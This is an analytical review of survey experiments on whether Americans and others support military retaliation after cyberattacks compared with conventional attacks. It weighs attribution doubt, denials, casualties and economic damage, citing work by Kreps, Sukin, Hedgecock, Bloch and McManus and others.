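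In the economic scenarios, respondents may have pictured different death tolls, because people tend to imagine casualties when a scenario doesn't rule them out. Readers might well assume that workers died if aircraft bombed a power plant and caused heavy financial losses, but might not assume so if hackers shut the plant down.

Suppose that people who read about the hack were on average 70% sure who did it, that people who read about the bombing were 95% sure, and that each 10 points of certainty added 3 points of support for air strikes. Doubt about the attacker would then account for 7.5 points of the 13-point gap, leaving 5.5 for the weapon and everything else. Other plausible numbers would put the weapon's share close to zero or close to 13. The gap is the same in every case, so its size doesn't show how much of it is due to the weapon. Hedgecock and Sukin point out that many surveys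 that find a difference between cyber and physical attacks don't test what causes it.

#### What a fair test would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the weapon, a researcher would need to describe two attacks that are otherwise nearly identical. In both, a turbine hall explodes at night and kills the same number of people within minutes, and television crews film the fire. The same government claims responsibility the next morning, and intercepted orders show that it meant to kill the workers and plans no further attacks. The descriptions differ only in the sentence that attributes the explosion to either a missile or malware that disabled the plant's safety controls.

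Respondents should then say who they think carried out the attack, whether the attackers meant to kill and whether they expect another attack, because readers don't always believe what a scenario tells them. If the groups gave the same answers to these questions and still differed over air strikes, that would be good evidence that the weapon matters in itself. If they then agreed about air strikes, the better explanation for the original gap would be that respondents had inferred different things about the attacks.

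Such a test would be less useful for predicting how the public would react to a typical cyberattack, in which the attacker denies responsibility and there is no footage of an explosion. The original 13-point gap may predict that reaction better, whatever its causes. The causes matter, however, if new facts emerge. A government could close the gap by publishing convincing evidence if the gap comes from doubt about the attacker or the motive, but demand would stay lower even after a confession if it comes from the weapon.

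### Approval of weapons when the attacker is known

Allison, Herzog and Sukin ran an experiment that removes some of these inferences, although they designed it to learn which weapons Americans consider too brutal for their own military to use. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. Each respondent rated twenty possible strikes on a five-point approval scale. The strikes varied at random in target country, weapon, chance of success (65% or 95%) and number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

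Respondents knew who would be attacking and why, so they had no reason to infer either from the weapon. The estimates below show how much each feature changed approval, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
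| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

These results strongly support the general idea that people react to the category of weapon. Using a nuclear weapon reduced approval more than raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" did. Expected retaliation doesn't seem to explain this, because respondents thought strikes with cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke a counterattack, yet approved of them far more than of nuclear strikes.

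The results give much less support to the idea that using cyber means brings leniency when many people die. When the strike killed "some" people, approval was 0.17 points higher for cyber than for conventional weapons, a statistically significant difference. When it killed "many" or "a massive amount", the advantage was about 0.01, though the decline just missed significance at both levels. When respondents had to choose between two strikes, they preferred cyber weapons overall, which suggests a mild preference that appears mainly in direct comparisons.

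If Americans thought that killing by computer was less serious than killing by bomb, they would probably approve more of cyber strikes at every death toll. In the experiment by Allison and colleagues, they barely did. This makes it more likely that the 13-point gap reflects beliefs about the enemy, or reluctance to answer a hack with bombs, than a feeling that cyber killing is less bad. However, Allison and colleagues asked about attacks by the respondents' own country, and people may judge an enemy's weapons differently. The results also weakly suggest that cyber means matter most when deaths are few, as they seemed to in the three-country experiment.

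### Whether familiarity will close the gap

Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans can't yet imagine a deadly cyberattack. If so, the gap should shrink once they have seen one. Allison and colleagues likewise write that lethal attacks may change public perceptions. Real cases have come closer to the scenarios over time. A 2015 cyberattack cut off power to more than 230,000 Ukrainians in freezing weather, and hackers attacked the safety systems of a Saudi refinery in 2017. But these events happened abroad, and respondents to the 2023 survey still rated cyber weapons the most acceptable of the six kinds.

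Focal points depend partly on precedent, which gives a reason to expect that familiarity with cyberattacks will instead strengthen the firebreak. Each time a government answers a cyberattack with sanctions or indictments, it becomes more natural to expect the same response next time. The United States indicted Chinese military hackers and imposed sanctions on North Korea after the hack of Sony, and in 2017 Farrell and Glaser knew of no state that had responded to a cyberattack with physical force. In 2025 a contributor to War on the Rocks, a national security website, was still writing about why cyber conflict had not escalated into conventional war.

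Both predictions can be right, depending on what people have become familiar with. Years of thefts, leaks and outages without military retaliation should make restraint seem normal after such attacks. A cyberattack that killed many Americans would break that pattern and could make people less reluctant to respond with force, at least to other lethal attacks. The precedents are also weaker evidence than they look. Farrell and Glaser note that the United States had never suffered a cyberattack large enough to make physical retaliation seem natural, and that a government may hold back because it fears the consequences, even when it thinks the attacker has crossed a line.

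Recent surveys offer only indirect evidence on this question. In POLITICO's 2026 poll, majorities called some cyberattacks acts of war, which suggests that years of hacking haven't made people indifferent to serious cases. But the poll didn't compare cyberattacks with bombings or track opinion over time. If knowledge of cybersecurity can stand in for familiarity, the reactions of the more knowledgeable Americans in Gomez and Winger's experiment are evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people treat a lethal hack like any other lethal attack. However, those respondents may have reacted that way because they didn't believe the scenario.

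## The view that doubt about the attacker matters most

Kreps and Schneider's respondents may have wanted fewer air strikes after a lethal hack because they assumed nobody could be sure who the hackers were. Hedgecock and Sukin think this kind of doubt explains most of the difference in public reactions.

### Varying certainty and timing as well as the weapon

Hedgecock and Sukin tested all three explanations in one vignette experiment. They varied the means of attack, the scale of its effects, how certain the attribution was and how long attribution took. Stating the certainty and timing gave respondents less reason to infer them from the means of attack.

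They call an attack more covert when attribution is slower or less certain, and they found that covertness affected support for retaliation more than any other factor they varied. Slow discovery and uncertain attribution both lowered support, after physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack, which conflicts with the large effect of deaths that Kreps and Das found.

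Even if the type of attack made no difference, the public would still usually demand less retaliation after a cyberattack because of doubt about who did it. Suppose, hypothetically, that for both bombings and hacks, 65% of people support retaliation when the government identifies the attacker quickly and confidently, and 45% when it does so slowly and tentatively. If governments quickly and confidently identify the attacker after nine in ten bombings but only three in ten hacks, average support will be 63% after bombings and 51% after hacks, a 12-point gap due entirely to doubt.

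Bloch and McManus (2024) point out in *Denying the Obvious* that respondents in the experiment learned about the attacker only from a terse statement by their own government, and that the accused country made no reply. The government's stated level of certainty would probably matter less in a real crisis, when people would also hear from journalists, foreign governments, opposition politicians and the suspect.

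The reason delay should matter once the attacker is known is also less clear. Anger might fade with time, but Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, cite research in which anger was Americans' most common emotional response to the September 11 attacks, both immediately and a year later. They also note that retaliation long after an attack may be practically or politically unfeasible. A missile strike nine months after a hack can look like the start of a new conflict, and people may reasonably doubt that a hack the government took nine months to notice justifies a war.

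### How sure the public needs to be

Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler measured the effect of certainty about the attacker more finely in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* describes a typical question, in which respondents compared two cyberattacks on the United States. Intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China had carried out one and 40% certain that Britain had carried out the other. The options also varied in the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation. Respondents then chose what to do, including whether to retaliate and against whom.

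Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker's identity fell. The researchers put the threshold for public support at about 60% certainty, though it varied by suspect.

A simple model shows why a threshold might fall there. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is guilty, *B* the benefit of punishing a guilty country and *C* the harm of punishing an innocent one. Retaliation is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, if *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). A threshold of 60% implies that people consider a mistaken retaliation one and a half times as bad as a correct one is good. If a mistaken air strike were three times as bad as a correct one was good, the threshold would be 75%.

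The model suggests that 60% is not a safe guide to support for military force. Jardine and his coauthors asked about economic, diplomatic and military responses, and sanctions on the wrong target are much easier to undo than a missile strike. The public may therefore require considerably more certainty for air strikes than for sanctions. Respondents are also probably less calculating than the model assumes.

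#### Filling the gap with what people already believe

People who were told that the government was 50% sure China was responsible were more supportive of retaliation than people who were told the same about Britain. Jardine and colleagues explain this with cognitive schemas, the preconceptions about other countries that people rely on when the facts are unclear. They argue that people feel goodwill toward allies, so doubt about an ally's guilt greatly weakens support for retaliation, and that people give rivals the benefit of the doubt less often.

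Two kinds of reasoning could produce this pattern. Respondents might have thought the true probability was higher for China than the stated 50%, which would raise *p* in the model. That would be sensible if they knew that China often hacked American targets and Britain did not. Or they might have accepted the 50% but cared less about wrongly punishing China, which would lower *C*. Better evidence would help a falsely accused rival less in the second case, because people would still need less proof to punish it.

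According to Georgia Tech, whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, a study of how Americans judge attribution claims, also found that opinion was polarized by party, particularly over the threat from Russia. The researchers tested whether endorsements from politicians, intelligence agencies and independent organizations changed confidence in such claims. They also tried to determine whether partisans were sincere or cheering for their own side. This matters because someone who privately believes the evidence but disputes it in a survey might still support retaliation in a real crisis.

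#### A result that seems to contradict the threshold

Kreps and Das found that Americans were about equally willing to retaliate whether Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" responsible. This looks like evidence against the idea that doubt matters most, and it is hard to attribute to chance because the experiment had nearly 2,000 participants.

The results are compatible if certainty matters mainly around a threshold. Many readers would take "probably" to mean a chance of 60% or more, and people require less proof against a rival such as Russia, so both versions of the scenario may have put respondents above their threshold. People may also pay more attention to the difference between 40% and 70% in a side-by-side comparison than to one adverb in a long news story.

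American officials who publicly accuse Russia or China of a major hack usually express at least moderate confidence. If that already satisfies most people, doubt about the attacker can't explain much of the remaining reluctance to retaliate. It would matter mainly before the accusation, or when prominent people dispute it.

### What Americans wanted after SolarWinds

On this view, the SolarWinds hack had most of the features that should weaken demand for retaliation. The intruders had been active since March 2020, but investigators discovered them only in December. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia, Russia denied it, and President Trump said the media were exaggerating and everything was "under control". The hackers stole information from the Pentagon, the Treasury, nuclear laboratories and large companies, but killed nobody.

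Leah Matchett, Lauren Sukin and Kathryn Hedgecock polled about 2,500 Americans shortly after the discovery and reported the results in The National Interest. When asked which response they most preferred, 42% chose a cyber or physical attack on Russia, 42% chose sanctions, 9% chose a public denunciation and 6% opposed any response. In a hypothetical case where a Russian-sponsored "physical, in-person attack" led to the theft of large amounts of personal information, more than two thirds preferred a cyber or physical attack in return.

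The reported harm in both cases was stolen information, so the difference of about 25 points is hard to explain if deaths determine demand for retaliation, unless respondents imagined that the in-person attackers had hurt someone. This comparison of data theft by hackers and by intruders is also one of the few that come close to testing a physical attack without casualties.

Yet the poll can't show whether doubt caused the difference. One case was real and the other imaginary, and only one was described using the word "attack" and with a stated sponsor. Respondents may also have seen SolarWinds as ordinary spying. Matchett and her coauthors note that scholars generally regard such hacks as intelligence gathering, which states accept from one another, although Biden called SolarWinds a cyberattack and Senator Mitt Romney called it an invasion.

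The size of the gap is uncertain too. The article's figures by sex imply that 59% of men and 40% of women preferred a cyber or physical attack, which would average about 50% in a sample with equal numbers of each, not the overall figure of 42%. If 50% is more accurate, the difference from the imaginary physical theft shrinks to somewhat less than 20 points.

A second poll gives a better idea of what kind of retaliation people wanted. For *SolarWinds Hack*, Smeltz and Helm asked 1,021 American adults in January 2021 about several responses separately. At least seven in ten supported more sanctions, whatever their party. Among both Democrats and Republicans, nearly half favored cyberattacks on the Russian government's computers, but no more than a quarter favored cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, and no more than 12% air strikes on military targets.

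The people who had followed the story most closely were more willing to retaliate by cyber means. Among them, 60% favored attacking government computers and 33% favored attacking civilian infrastructure, but only 13% favored air strikes, about the same as everyone else. They had presumably heard the most about the evidence against Russia, so if doubt were the main obstacle to air strikes, more of them should have supported strikes. The comparison is weak because people who choose to follow the news closely may differ from others in many other ways. Still, it suggests that removing doubt might increase support for hacking back but have little effect on support for bombing.

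### Attackers who deny what everyone can see

A government can keep denying an operation even when there is little doubt that it was responsible. When soldiers without insignia appeared in Ukraine in 2014, outside observers quickly recognized them as Russian, but the Kremlin denied it for over a year. Silence can have a similar effect. Israel said nothing for more than a decade about its 2007 air strike on a Syrian nuclear facility.

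Sukin and Hedgecock describe two common ways for a government to make an attack deniable. It can use a deniable actor, such as an armed group it sponsors. Even when everyone knows about the sponsorship, it is hard to prove that the government ordered a particular attack, because sponsors don't fully control these groups. The government can also use deniable means, such as a cyberattack. Few people understand the technical evidence, and the victim may be unable to publish it without revealing how its intelligence agencies work or which of its systems remain vulnerable.

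Bloch and McManus suggest that a denial can reduce demand for retaliation even if nobody believes it, because an admission turns an attack into a public dare that the victim can't ignore without looking weak. They compare this to a professor who bans outside reading in class. Ignoring a student who glances at a phone hardly makes the professor look weak, because the professor might not have noticed, but ignoring a student who holds up a newspaper does. An open attack may also be more humiliating because the attacker doesn't bother to hide it. And some people will believe the denial, especially if they distrust their own government and media.

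#### The effect of a denial after a physical attack

In three survey experiments by Bloch and McManus, respondents read about naval ships attacking American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sinking two. Some read that the accused country had claimed responsibility, and others that it had denied involvement. The accounts were otherwise identical, so the experiments show how a denial affects demand for retaliation after an attack that involves no hacking.

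In the main experiment, 954 Americans considered a scenario in which independent observers said the ships looked Iranian. Iran's denial lowered support for an escalatory response by nearly 14 points on a 0-to-100 scale combining public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war. Support for air strikes fell by 22% and support for war by 19%. The fall in support for air strikes is proportionally about as large as the one Kreps and Schneider found, from 55% to 42%, when they replaced a conventional attack with a cyberattack. The two teams measured support differently, but the similarity shows that denial and doubt can produce a gap of that size without any change of weapon.

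The second experiment, with 477 people, replaced Iran with Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States. The effect of the denial was about 50% larger. This fits the finding by Jardine and his coauthors that people give friendly countries the benefit of the doubt.

The third experiment is the best test of whether deniability works without uncertainty. Its 492 respondents read that evidence from crew members, sailors on nearby ships, American satellite images, foreign intelligence and independent journalists showed Iran was responsible. The effect of Iran's denial was less than a quarter of its original size and just short of statistical significance. The denial significantly reduced support for condemnation and sanctions, but not for air strikes or war.

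Most of the benefit of a denial therefore seems to disappear when the evidence is overwhelming. Bloch and McManus reached a similar conclusion when they used mediation analysis to estimate why denials worked:

| Share of the denial's effect that passed through each belief | Iran, some evidence | Qatar, some evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less certainty about who attacked | 32% | 60% |
| Less concern about the country's reputation | 22% | 23% |

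Feeling less insulted accounted for another 10% in the Iranian case. The estimates depend on the same strong assumption as the mediation analysis of anger by Shandler and colleagues, so the exact shares aren't reliable. But certainty accounted for the largest share in both experiments, and even in the third, the denial made people less sure that Iran was responsible. After Bloch and McManus accounted for this loss of certainty, the denial's remaining effect pointed toward more support for escalation, though it was not significant, perhaps because some people saw through the lie and resented it.

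Bloch and McManus cite an earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, however, that found no effect of denials. Americans were about equally willing to support an air strike or war against Russia whether it claimed or denied responsibility for an explosion at a NATO base. Russia's military power may explain the different result, because people who think bombing Russia is too dangerous will oppose it either way.

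### Cadets and an attack in Somalia

In their experiment with West Point cadets, Sukin and Hedgecock varied both the weapon and the attacker to examine deniable means and deniable actors together. Some cadets read about an attack by the Iranian army, some about one by an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, and some about one by an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Every version had the same twelve casualties, four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians.

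The estimates below show, in percentage points, how these features changed the share of cadets who preferred each kind of response. They adjust for the cadets' demographics and political views.

| Change in the scenario | Any military response | Cyber response | Cyber or physical strike on a state | Physical strike on a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber instead of armed attack | +6 (not significant) | +32 | +6 (not significant) | −8 |
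| Iranian-sponsored insurgents instead of Iranian army | +5 (not significant) | +1 (not significant) | −32 | −21 |
| Insurgents with no named sponsor instead of Iranian army | +10 | −2 (not significant) | −34 | −24 |

Cadets were at least as willing to respond militarily after a cyberattack as after an armed one, but more of them chose cyber responses and fewer chose physical ones. Cyber responses were 32 percentage points more common after the cyberattack, while military responses of all kinds were only 6 points more common, so physical responses must have been about 27 points less common, allowing for rounding. A third of cadets still answered the cyberattack with physical force, which is too many for a strict firebreak. Only 12% answered an armed attack with a cyber response.

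#### More room to escalate from below

This preference for replying in kind seems to conflict with the much higher rate of escalation after cyberattacks (40.7%, against 5.0% after armed attacks). The rule for counting escalation partly explains this. A response counted as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical force or shifted the target from an insurgent group to a state, even if it became milder in the other respect. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, cadets could therefore escalate by hacking Iran or by physically attacking either the insurgents or Iran.

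If participants had chosen responses at random, an average of about 38% would have escalated after cyberattacks and 19% after armed attacks. This estimate extends Sukin and Hedgecock's random-choice benchmark to all the scenarios and assumes that the options were the same when the insurgents had no named sponsor. The options alone would therefore make escalation twice as common after cyberattacks, but it was eight times as common.

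Cadets escalated after cyberattacks about as often as they would have by choosing at random, but only about a quarter as often after armed attacks. So the contrast comes more from their restraint after armed attacks than from unusual aggression after cyberattacks. Sukin and Hedgecock found the same pattern when they counted only moves from cyber to physical force, or only moves from an insurgent group to a state.

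On this view, deniable attacks make some escalation more likely but keep it at a lower level, because the risks of escalating are greater higher up the escalation ladder. Moving from the first rung of a ten-rung ladder to the second risks little, while moving from the ninth to the tenth could be catastrophic. A cyber reply to a cyberattack may also do too little damage to deter the next one, which gives the victim a reason to go slightly further. Going much further could convince the opponent that war is inevitable.

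#### Whether the experiment was about doubt at all

The scenario always stated which army or group had attacked, and nobody in it denied responsibility. Sukin and Hedgecock interpret the effects of cyber means and proxies as effects of deniability, because governments use both to distance themselves from attacks. But the means-based view also predicts the drop of about 27 points in physical responses, since the casualties and the stated attacker were the same and only the kind of attack changed. A version in which Iran either admitted or denied the cyberattack would help separate the two explanations.

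Comparing the two insurgent groups tests the effect of uncertainty more directly. Cadets knew that Iran sponsored one group, and 71% of those who read about it thought the ties were strong. They had to guess who, if anyone, sponsored the other. Of 245 cadets, 104 thought it had no state sponsor, 44 suspected Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia. Yet compared with an attack by the Iranian army, support for a physical strike on a state fell almost as much when cadets knew Iran was the sponsor (21 points) as when they had to guess (24 points).

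Using a proxy therefore seems to have protected the sponsor almost completely, even when its identity was known. This supports the distinction between deniability and uncertainty, but a simpler explanation may be that many people would rather punish the group that carried out an attack than the government that paid it, even when they have no doubt that both were involved. The comparison probably also understates the effect of doubt, because the estimates for strikes on a state appear to leave out the cadets who thought the second group had no sponsor.

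Doubt about the attacker played only a small role in the cadets' written explanations. One wrote that the United States could not necessarily prove Iran's backing and would look "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran, but Sukin and Hedgecock say that such answers were relatively rare. Far more cadets wrote about proportionality, the danger of a wider war and the need to discourage further attacks. Words related to "proportional" appeared 89 times and "war" 50 times. Another cadet, whose reasons would apply even if Iran had confessed, preferred a cyberattack, thinking that doing nothing would invite a repeat while a physical attack might escalate the conflict too much.

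### When an attack makes people more certain

Pischedda and colleagues argue that people's certainty about who attacked them depends on their emotions as well as on the evidence. The argument so far has considered only the evidence. They wanted to explain why a country that suffers an unclaimed attack is often sure who did it, while other countries with the same information are not. Their explanation is that the victims are angrier, and that anger makes people want someone to blame, feel more certain and examine the evidence less carefully.

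They tested this in December 2019 with an experiment in which 402 people read about a terrorist attack from the viewpoint of either the country attacked or another country. The results make the argument more plausible. Research on criminal trials is also consistent with it. In one study that Pischedda and colleagues cite, mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs of the crime became angrier, were more likely to convict and were more confident that the prosecution had enough evidence. The photographs showed how terrible the crime was but did not help identify who committed it.

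If the same thing happens after attacks on a country, deaths could increase demand for retaliation partly by reducing doubt about who was responsible. If the government is only 60% sure of the culprit, people who read about a frozen payment system might notice that doubt, while people who read about a derailed train might feel sure. The effects-based and doubt-based views would then describe two parts of the same process.

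That possibility makes the experiments harder to interpret, because telling every respondent that the government is 60% certain doesn't ensure that they all feel equally certain. To separate the effects of deaths and doubt, researchers need to ask respondents how sure they are after they read the scenario, as Bloch and McManus did. Hedgecock and Sukin's results suggest that the effect of harm on certainty may be small, at least in a survey. Support for retaliation did not rise with the scale of the attack, as it should have if larger attacks had made people much surer about the culprit.

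## Why the experiments disagree, and whether damage without deaths is enough

The experiments disagree on two points. First, Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support air strikes after a cyberattack than after a conventional one, even when thousands had died, but the researchers who ran the three-country experiment found no significant difference between a derailment by hackers and one by conventional attackers. Second, Hedgecock and Sukin found that the scale of an attack made no difference to support for retaliation, whereas Kreps and Das found that deaths had a very large effect. Small samples explain much of the first disagreement. The second is harder to explain, and it matters for whether an attack that kills nobody can produce strong demand for retaliation.

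### Whether the gap survives when people die

Kreps and Schneider reported in Good Authority on a sample of almost 1,100 people, or about 122 for each of their nine scenarios if the groups were equal. If support is 42% in one group of that size and 55% in another, the standard error of the difference is √(0.42 × 0.58/122 + 0.55 × 0.45/122), or 6.3 percentage points.

The 13-point gap is therefore about twice its standard error, so it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from less than 1 point to about 25. The real group sizes could shift these figures somewhat. Even if the true gap is exactly 13 points, a repeat of the experiment with the same number of people would have only a slightly better than even chance of producing a significant result.

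The three-country experiment had larger groups, of about 360 people each. It found a 0.15-point gap between the two derailments on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.32. Converting both experiments' results into standard deviations, a measure of how much respondents typically differ from one another, makes them comparable. The published p-values imply a standard deviation of about 1.15 points, so the gap in the three-country experiment was 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval reaching up to 0.28. The fall from 55% to 42% among Kreps and Schneider's respondents is about 0.26 standard deviations, which is inside that interval.

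Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.01). That would be about 8 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. The average is rough because it mixes different countries, attacks and questions, and it may be too high if researchers are more likely to publish striking results. Still, the two estimates differ much more in statistical significance than in size.

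The West Point experiment suggests that the gap depends on the kind of retaliation. Cadets were less likely to want a physical strike against a state when the attack was carried out by cyber means, but they were no less likely to want some military response. The confidence interval for the effect on demand for a military response of any kind runs from a drop of about 1 point to a rise of about 12, which nearly rules out a fall in overall demand.

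In that scenario, Sukin and Hedgecock told cadets that the attackers had "just crossed the Somali border", even in the version where they then engaged in "cyber conflict" with American troops. This may have made support for physical strikes drop less than it otherwise would have, because hackers in the same country as their victims are easier to bomb than hackers on another continent.

The first disagreement therefore mostly disappears. A cyberattack probably creates modestly less public demand for air strikes than a physical attack does, even when people die. It is less clear whether it also creates less demand for military retaliation of any kind. It didn't among cadets, but many of Kreps and Schneider's respondents opposed even a cyberattack in return.

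### Similar distress, different demand

Cyberattacks might lead to less demand for air strikes because they upset people less. Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2023), in *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation*, tested whether they do. They used an internal meta-analysis, which pools a team's own experiments, including unpublished ones. Their analysis covered eighteen experiments from eight studies, conducted over six years with 6,020 people in the United States, Britain and Israel.

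Most participants watched realistic news reports about attacks on targets such as railways or water treatment plants, and some experienced an attack in virtual reality. Within each experiment, the cyber and conventional attacks had the same outcome, so either both killed people or neither did. The researchers combined anxiety, anger and perceived threat into a single measure of distress.

Distress was 0.07 standard deviations lower after cyberattacks than after conventional attacks, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.00. Shandler and colleagues conclude that there is no true difference. The interval only just reaches zero, so a slight difference is more likely than none, but it would be too small to matter much. People who saw a cyberattack were 0.70 standard deviations more distressed than people who saw no attack, a difference ten times as large.

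This result counts against Kreps and Schneider's suggestion that people hold back after cyberattacks because they find them less frightening. If people are about as upset either way, their reluctance to bomb must have some other cause, such as not knowing whom to bomb or thinking that bombing would be disproportionate.

Doubt about who carried out an attack could increase distress while reducing demand for retaliation. Shandler and colleagues expected people to feel more threatened when the authorities can't identify the attackers, because the attackers could strike again without being punished. They also cite the political scientist Erik Gartzke's opposing view that an anonymous attack may leave the public perplexed rather than terrorized.

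The meta-analysis is much weaker evidence about retaliation itself, because it left out support for retaliation. Shandler and colleagues argue from other research that distress leads the public to demand military action. But in one of the studies they cite, the three-country experiment, the cyberattacks raised anger without raising support for retaliation. That experiment also supplied about a third of the people in the meta-analysis.

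Shandler and colleagues also write that even nondestructive cyberattacks cause substantial psychological harm and lead directly to demands for a military response. Their pooled results don't establish this, because they combine lethal and nonlethal attacks. The team checked whether the results differed by country, experimental method and publication status, but did not report a separate estimate for nonlethal attacks.

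They also argue that a cyberattack that caused severe enough mental suffering could count as an armed attack under international law and entitle the victim to respond with force, even if it destroyed nothing. They acknowledge that their experiments did not measure whether the distress was that severe. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts that severe mental suffering can count as injury but excludes ordinary stress and fear when assessing harm to civilians.

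### Billions of dollars or several deaths

Leal and Musgrave's conjoint experiment offers more direct evidence on whether damage without deaths increases demand for retaliation. They showed Americans hypothetical cyberattacks that varied in economic damage, casualties, attacker, motive and target. The attackers included individuals, civilian hackers, terrorist groups and state agencies, and the targets included businesses, hospitals and the military. Some attacks came from abroad and others from within the United States. Respondents judged how severe each attack was and how the country should respond.

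In Leal and Musgrave's experiment, respondents generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but they became more willing to go further as the economic damage or casualties increased. Attacks with many deaths drew the harshest responses. But billions of dollars in damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths, according to *Ladder Theory*, an Inkstick Media newsletter article about the experiment. The motive and the target mattered less than the damage and casualties.

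If financial losses can have the same effect as deaths, an attack doesn't have to kill anyone to produce strong demand for retaliation. This result may also be compatible with the earlier experiments. The theft in the three-country experiment cost far less than billions of dollars, and Kreps and Das compared losses in the billions with hundreds or thousands of deaths, not several. All three results could occur if the public weighs money and lives on one rough scale of harm, where billions of dollars count about as much as a handful of deaths and far less than thousands.

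That falls short of showing that Americans would support air strikes over financial losses alone, because a harsher response could be a more damaging cyberattack rather than a bombing. Leal and Musgrave conclude that the public "prefers cyber retaliation but supports escalation only conditionally". They studied only cyberattacks, so their results can't show how people would react if a bomb did billions of dollars of damage without hurting anyone.

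Averaging could also hide whether the effect of economic damage depends on deaths. Suppose that half of the attacks costing billions also killed people, and that the high cost raised support for a harsh response by 10 points on average. The increase could have been 10 points whether or not anyone died, or 20 points when people died and zero when nobody did. In the second case, economic damage would increase support only when an attack also killed people. A separate estimate for attacks with no casualties would distinguish these possibilities.

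#### A threshold or a slope

Leal and Musgrave found that support for harsher options rose along a curve as people judged attacks to be more severe, and they reject the idea of a "bright line" between severe and less severe attacks. Their finding seems to contradict the lethality threshold.

Their conjoint is better suited to testing for a threshold. The three-country experiment had only two levels of harm, so it can't show whether support jumps suddenly or rises steadily as harm increases. Researchers would need several levels, such as zero, one, ten and a hundred deaths, to see where support increases most.

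However, the curve relates people's preferred responses to how severe they thought the attack was, not to the number of deaths, so the first death could still cause a sudden jump in perceived severity. A smooth average can also hide sharp thresholds that differ from person to person. If some people would support air strikes after one death, others only after a hundred, and others only after ten thousand, average support would rise gradually with the death toll.

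### Why scale might not matter

Hedgecock and Sukin's result could be consistent with Leal and Musgrave's if scale affects how harshly people want to retaliate more than whether they want to retaliate at all. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

| Preferred response (invented figures) | Small attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 50% | 25% |
| Cyberattack | 25% | 30% |
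| Air strikes | 5% | 25% |
| No retaliation | 20% | 20% |

If researchers asked these people only whether to retaliate, they would find 80% support in both cases and conclude that scale didn't matter. If they asked about air strikes, they would find five times as much support after the large attack. In Kreps and Das's real survey, too, deaths greatly increased support for air strikes but not for sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack. The two results are compatible if Hedgecock and Sukin's respondents had milder forms of retaliation in mind.

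The format of the surveys may also help explain the disagreement. People who read about a single attack may not know whether $3 billion in damage is a lot for a cyberattack, so a single scenario can understate the importance of scale. In a conjoint, people judge several attacks in a row. They can see which ones were worse and may infer that the researchers want them to respond to the difference, which can exaggerate the importance of scale. In real life people learn about attacks one at a time, but journalists usually tell them how the latest one compares with earlier ones.

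A third possible explanation, though it can't be the main one, is that scale matters less when people know how certain the government is about who attacked. Hedgecock and Sukin stated the level of certainty in their scenarios, but so did Kreps and Das, who still found that deaths had a large effect.

Researchers therefore have good evidence that many deaths increase support for air strikes, but they still disagree about whether greater harm increases support for retaliation in general. Hedgecock and Sukin could also have missed a modest effect if most people already favored retaliating.

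#### Reactions to real attacks without deaths

Americans have reacted to several real cyberattacks that caused serious harm without directly killing anyone. In May 2021, an attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries gasoline to the East Coast, caused a large shutdown of deliveries. A week later, 85% of Americans had heard about the attack, according to a YouGov poll cited by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. The Council concludes that the public seems to support most forms of retaliation for cyberattacks except conventional war.

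Opinion after the SolarWinds hack was similar and differed little between the two parties. The National Interest reports that 46% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans preferred a cyber or physical attack on Russia, and that independents were less likely to prefer one.

Hedgecock and Sukin cite research in which the public preferred restraint after foreign interference in elections. Such interference can do great political damage that is hard to count in deaths or dollars, so the results suggest that people don't demand forceful retaliation for every serious harm. They may respond more to losses they can picture, or they may think force wouldn't repair political damage.

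Damage without deaths is often enough to produce majority support for sanctions, and support for a retaliatory cyberattack sometimes comes close to a majority. There is much less evidence that such damage can produce majority support for air strikes, at least after a cyberattack. Only about one in six of Kreps and Das's respondents seem to have supported air strikes after the bank theft.

### Different attacks, attackers and questions

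The experiments differ in so many ways that no single feature can explain why their results conflict.

| Experiment | Harm with casualties | Harm without casualties | Question about retaliation | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Das | Hundreds or thousands dead after a meltdown | $3 billion or $30 billion lost from banks | Separate questions, including one on air strikes | 2,000 Americans |
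| Three-country experiment | Seven dead in a derailment | Tens of millions of dollars stolen | Average support for missile and cyber strikes | 1,848 Americans, Britons and Israelis |
| Kreps and Schneider | Thousands dead after an attack on a power plant | Economic damage from an attack on a power plant | Support for air strikes | Almost 1,100 Americans |
| Leal and Musgrave | Several to many deaths | Damage reaching billions of dollars | Choice among milder and harsher responses | Americans |
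| Sukin and Hedgecock | Twelve casualties in Somalia | Not included | One choice from eight responses | 735 West Point cadets |

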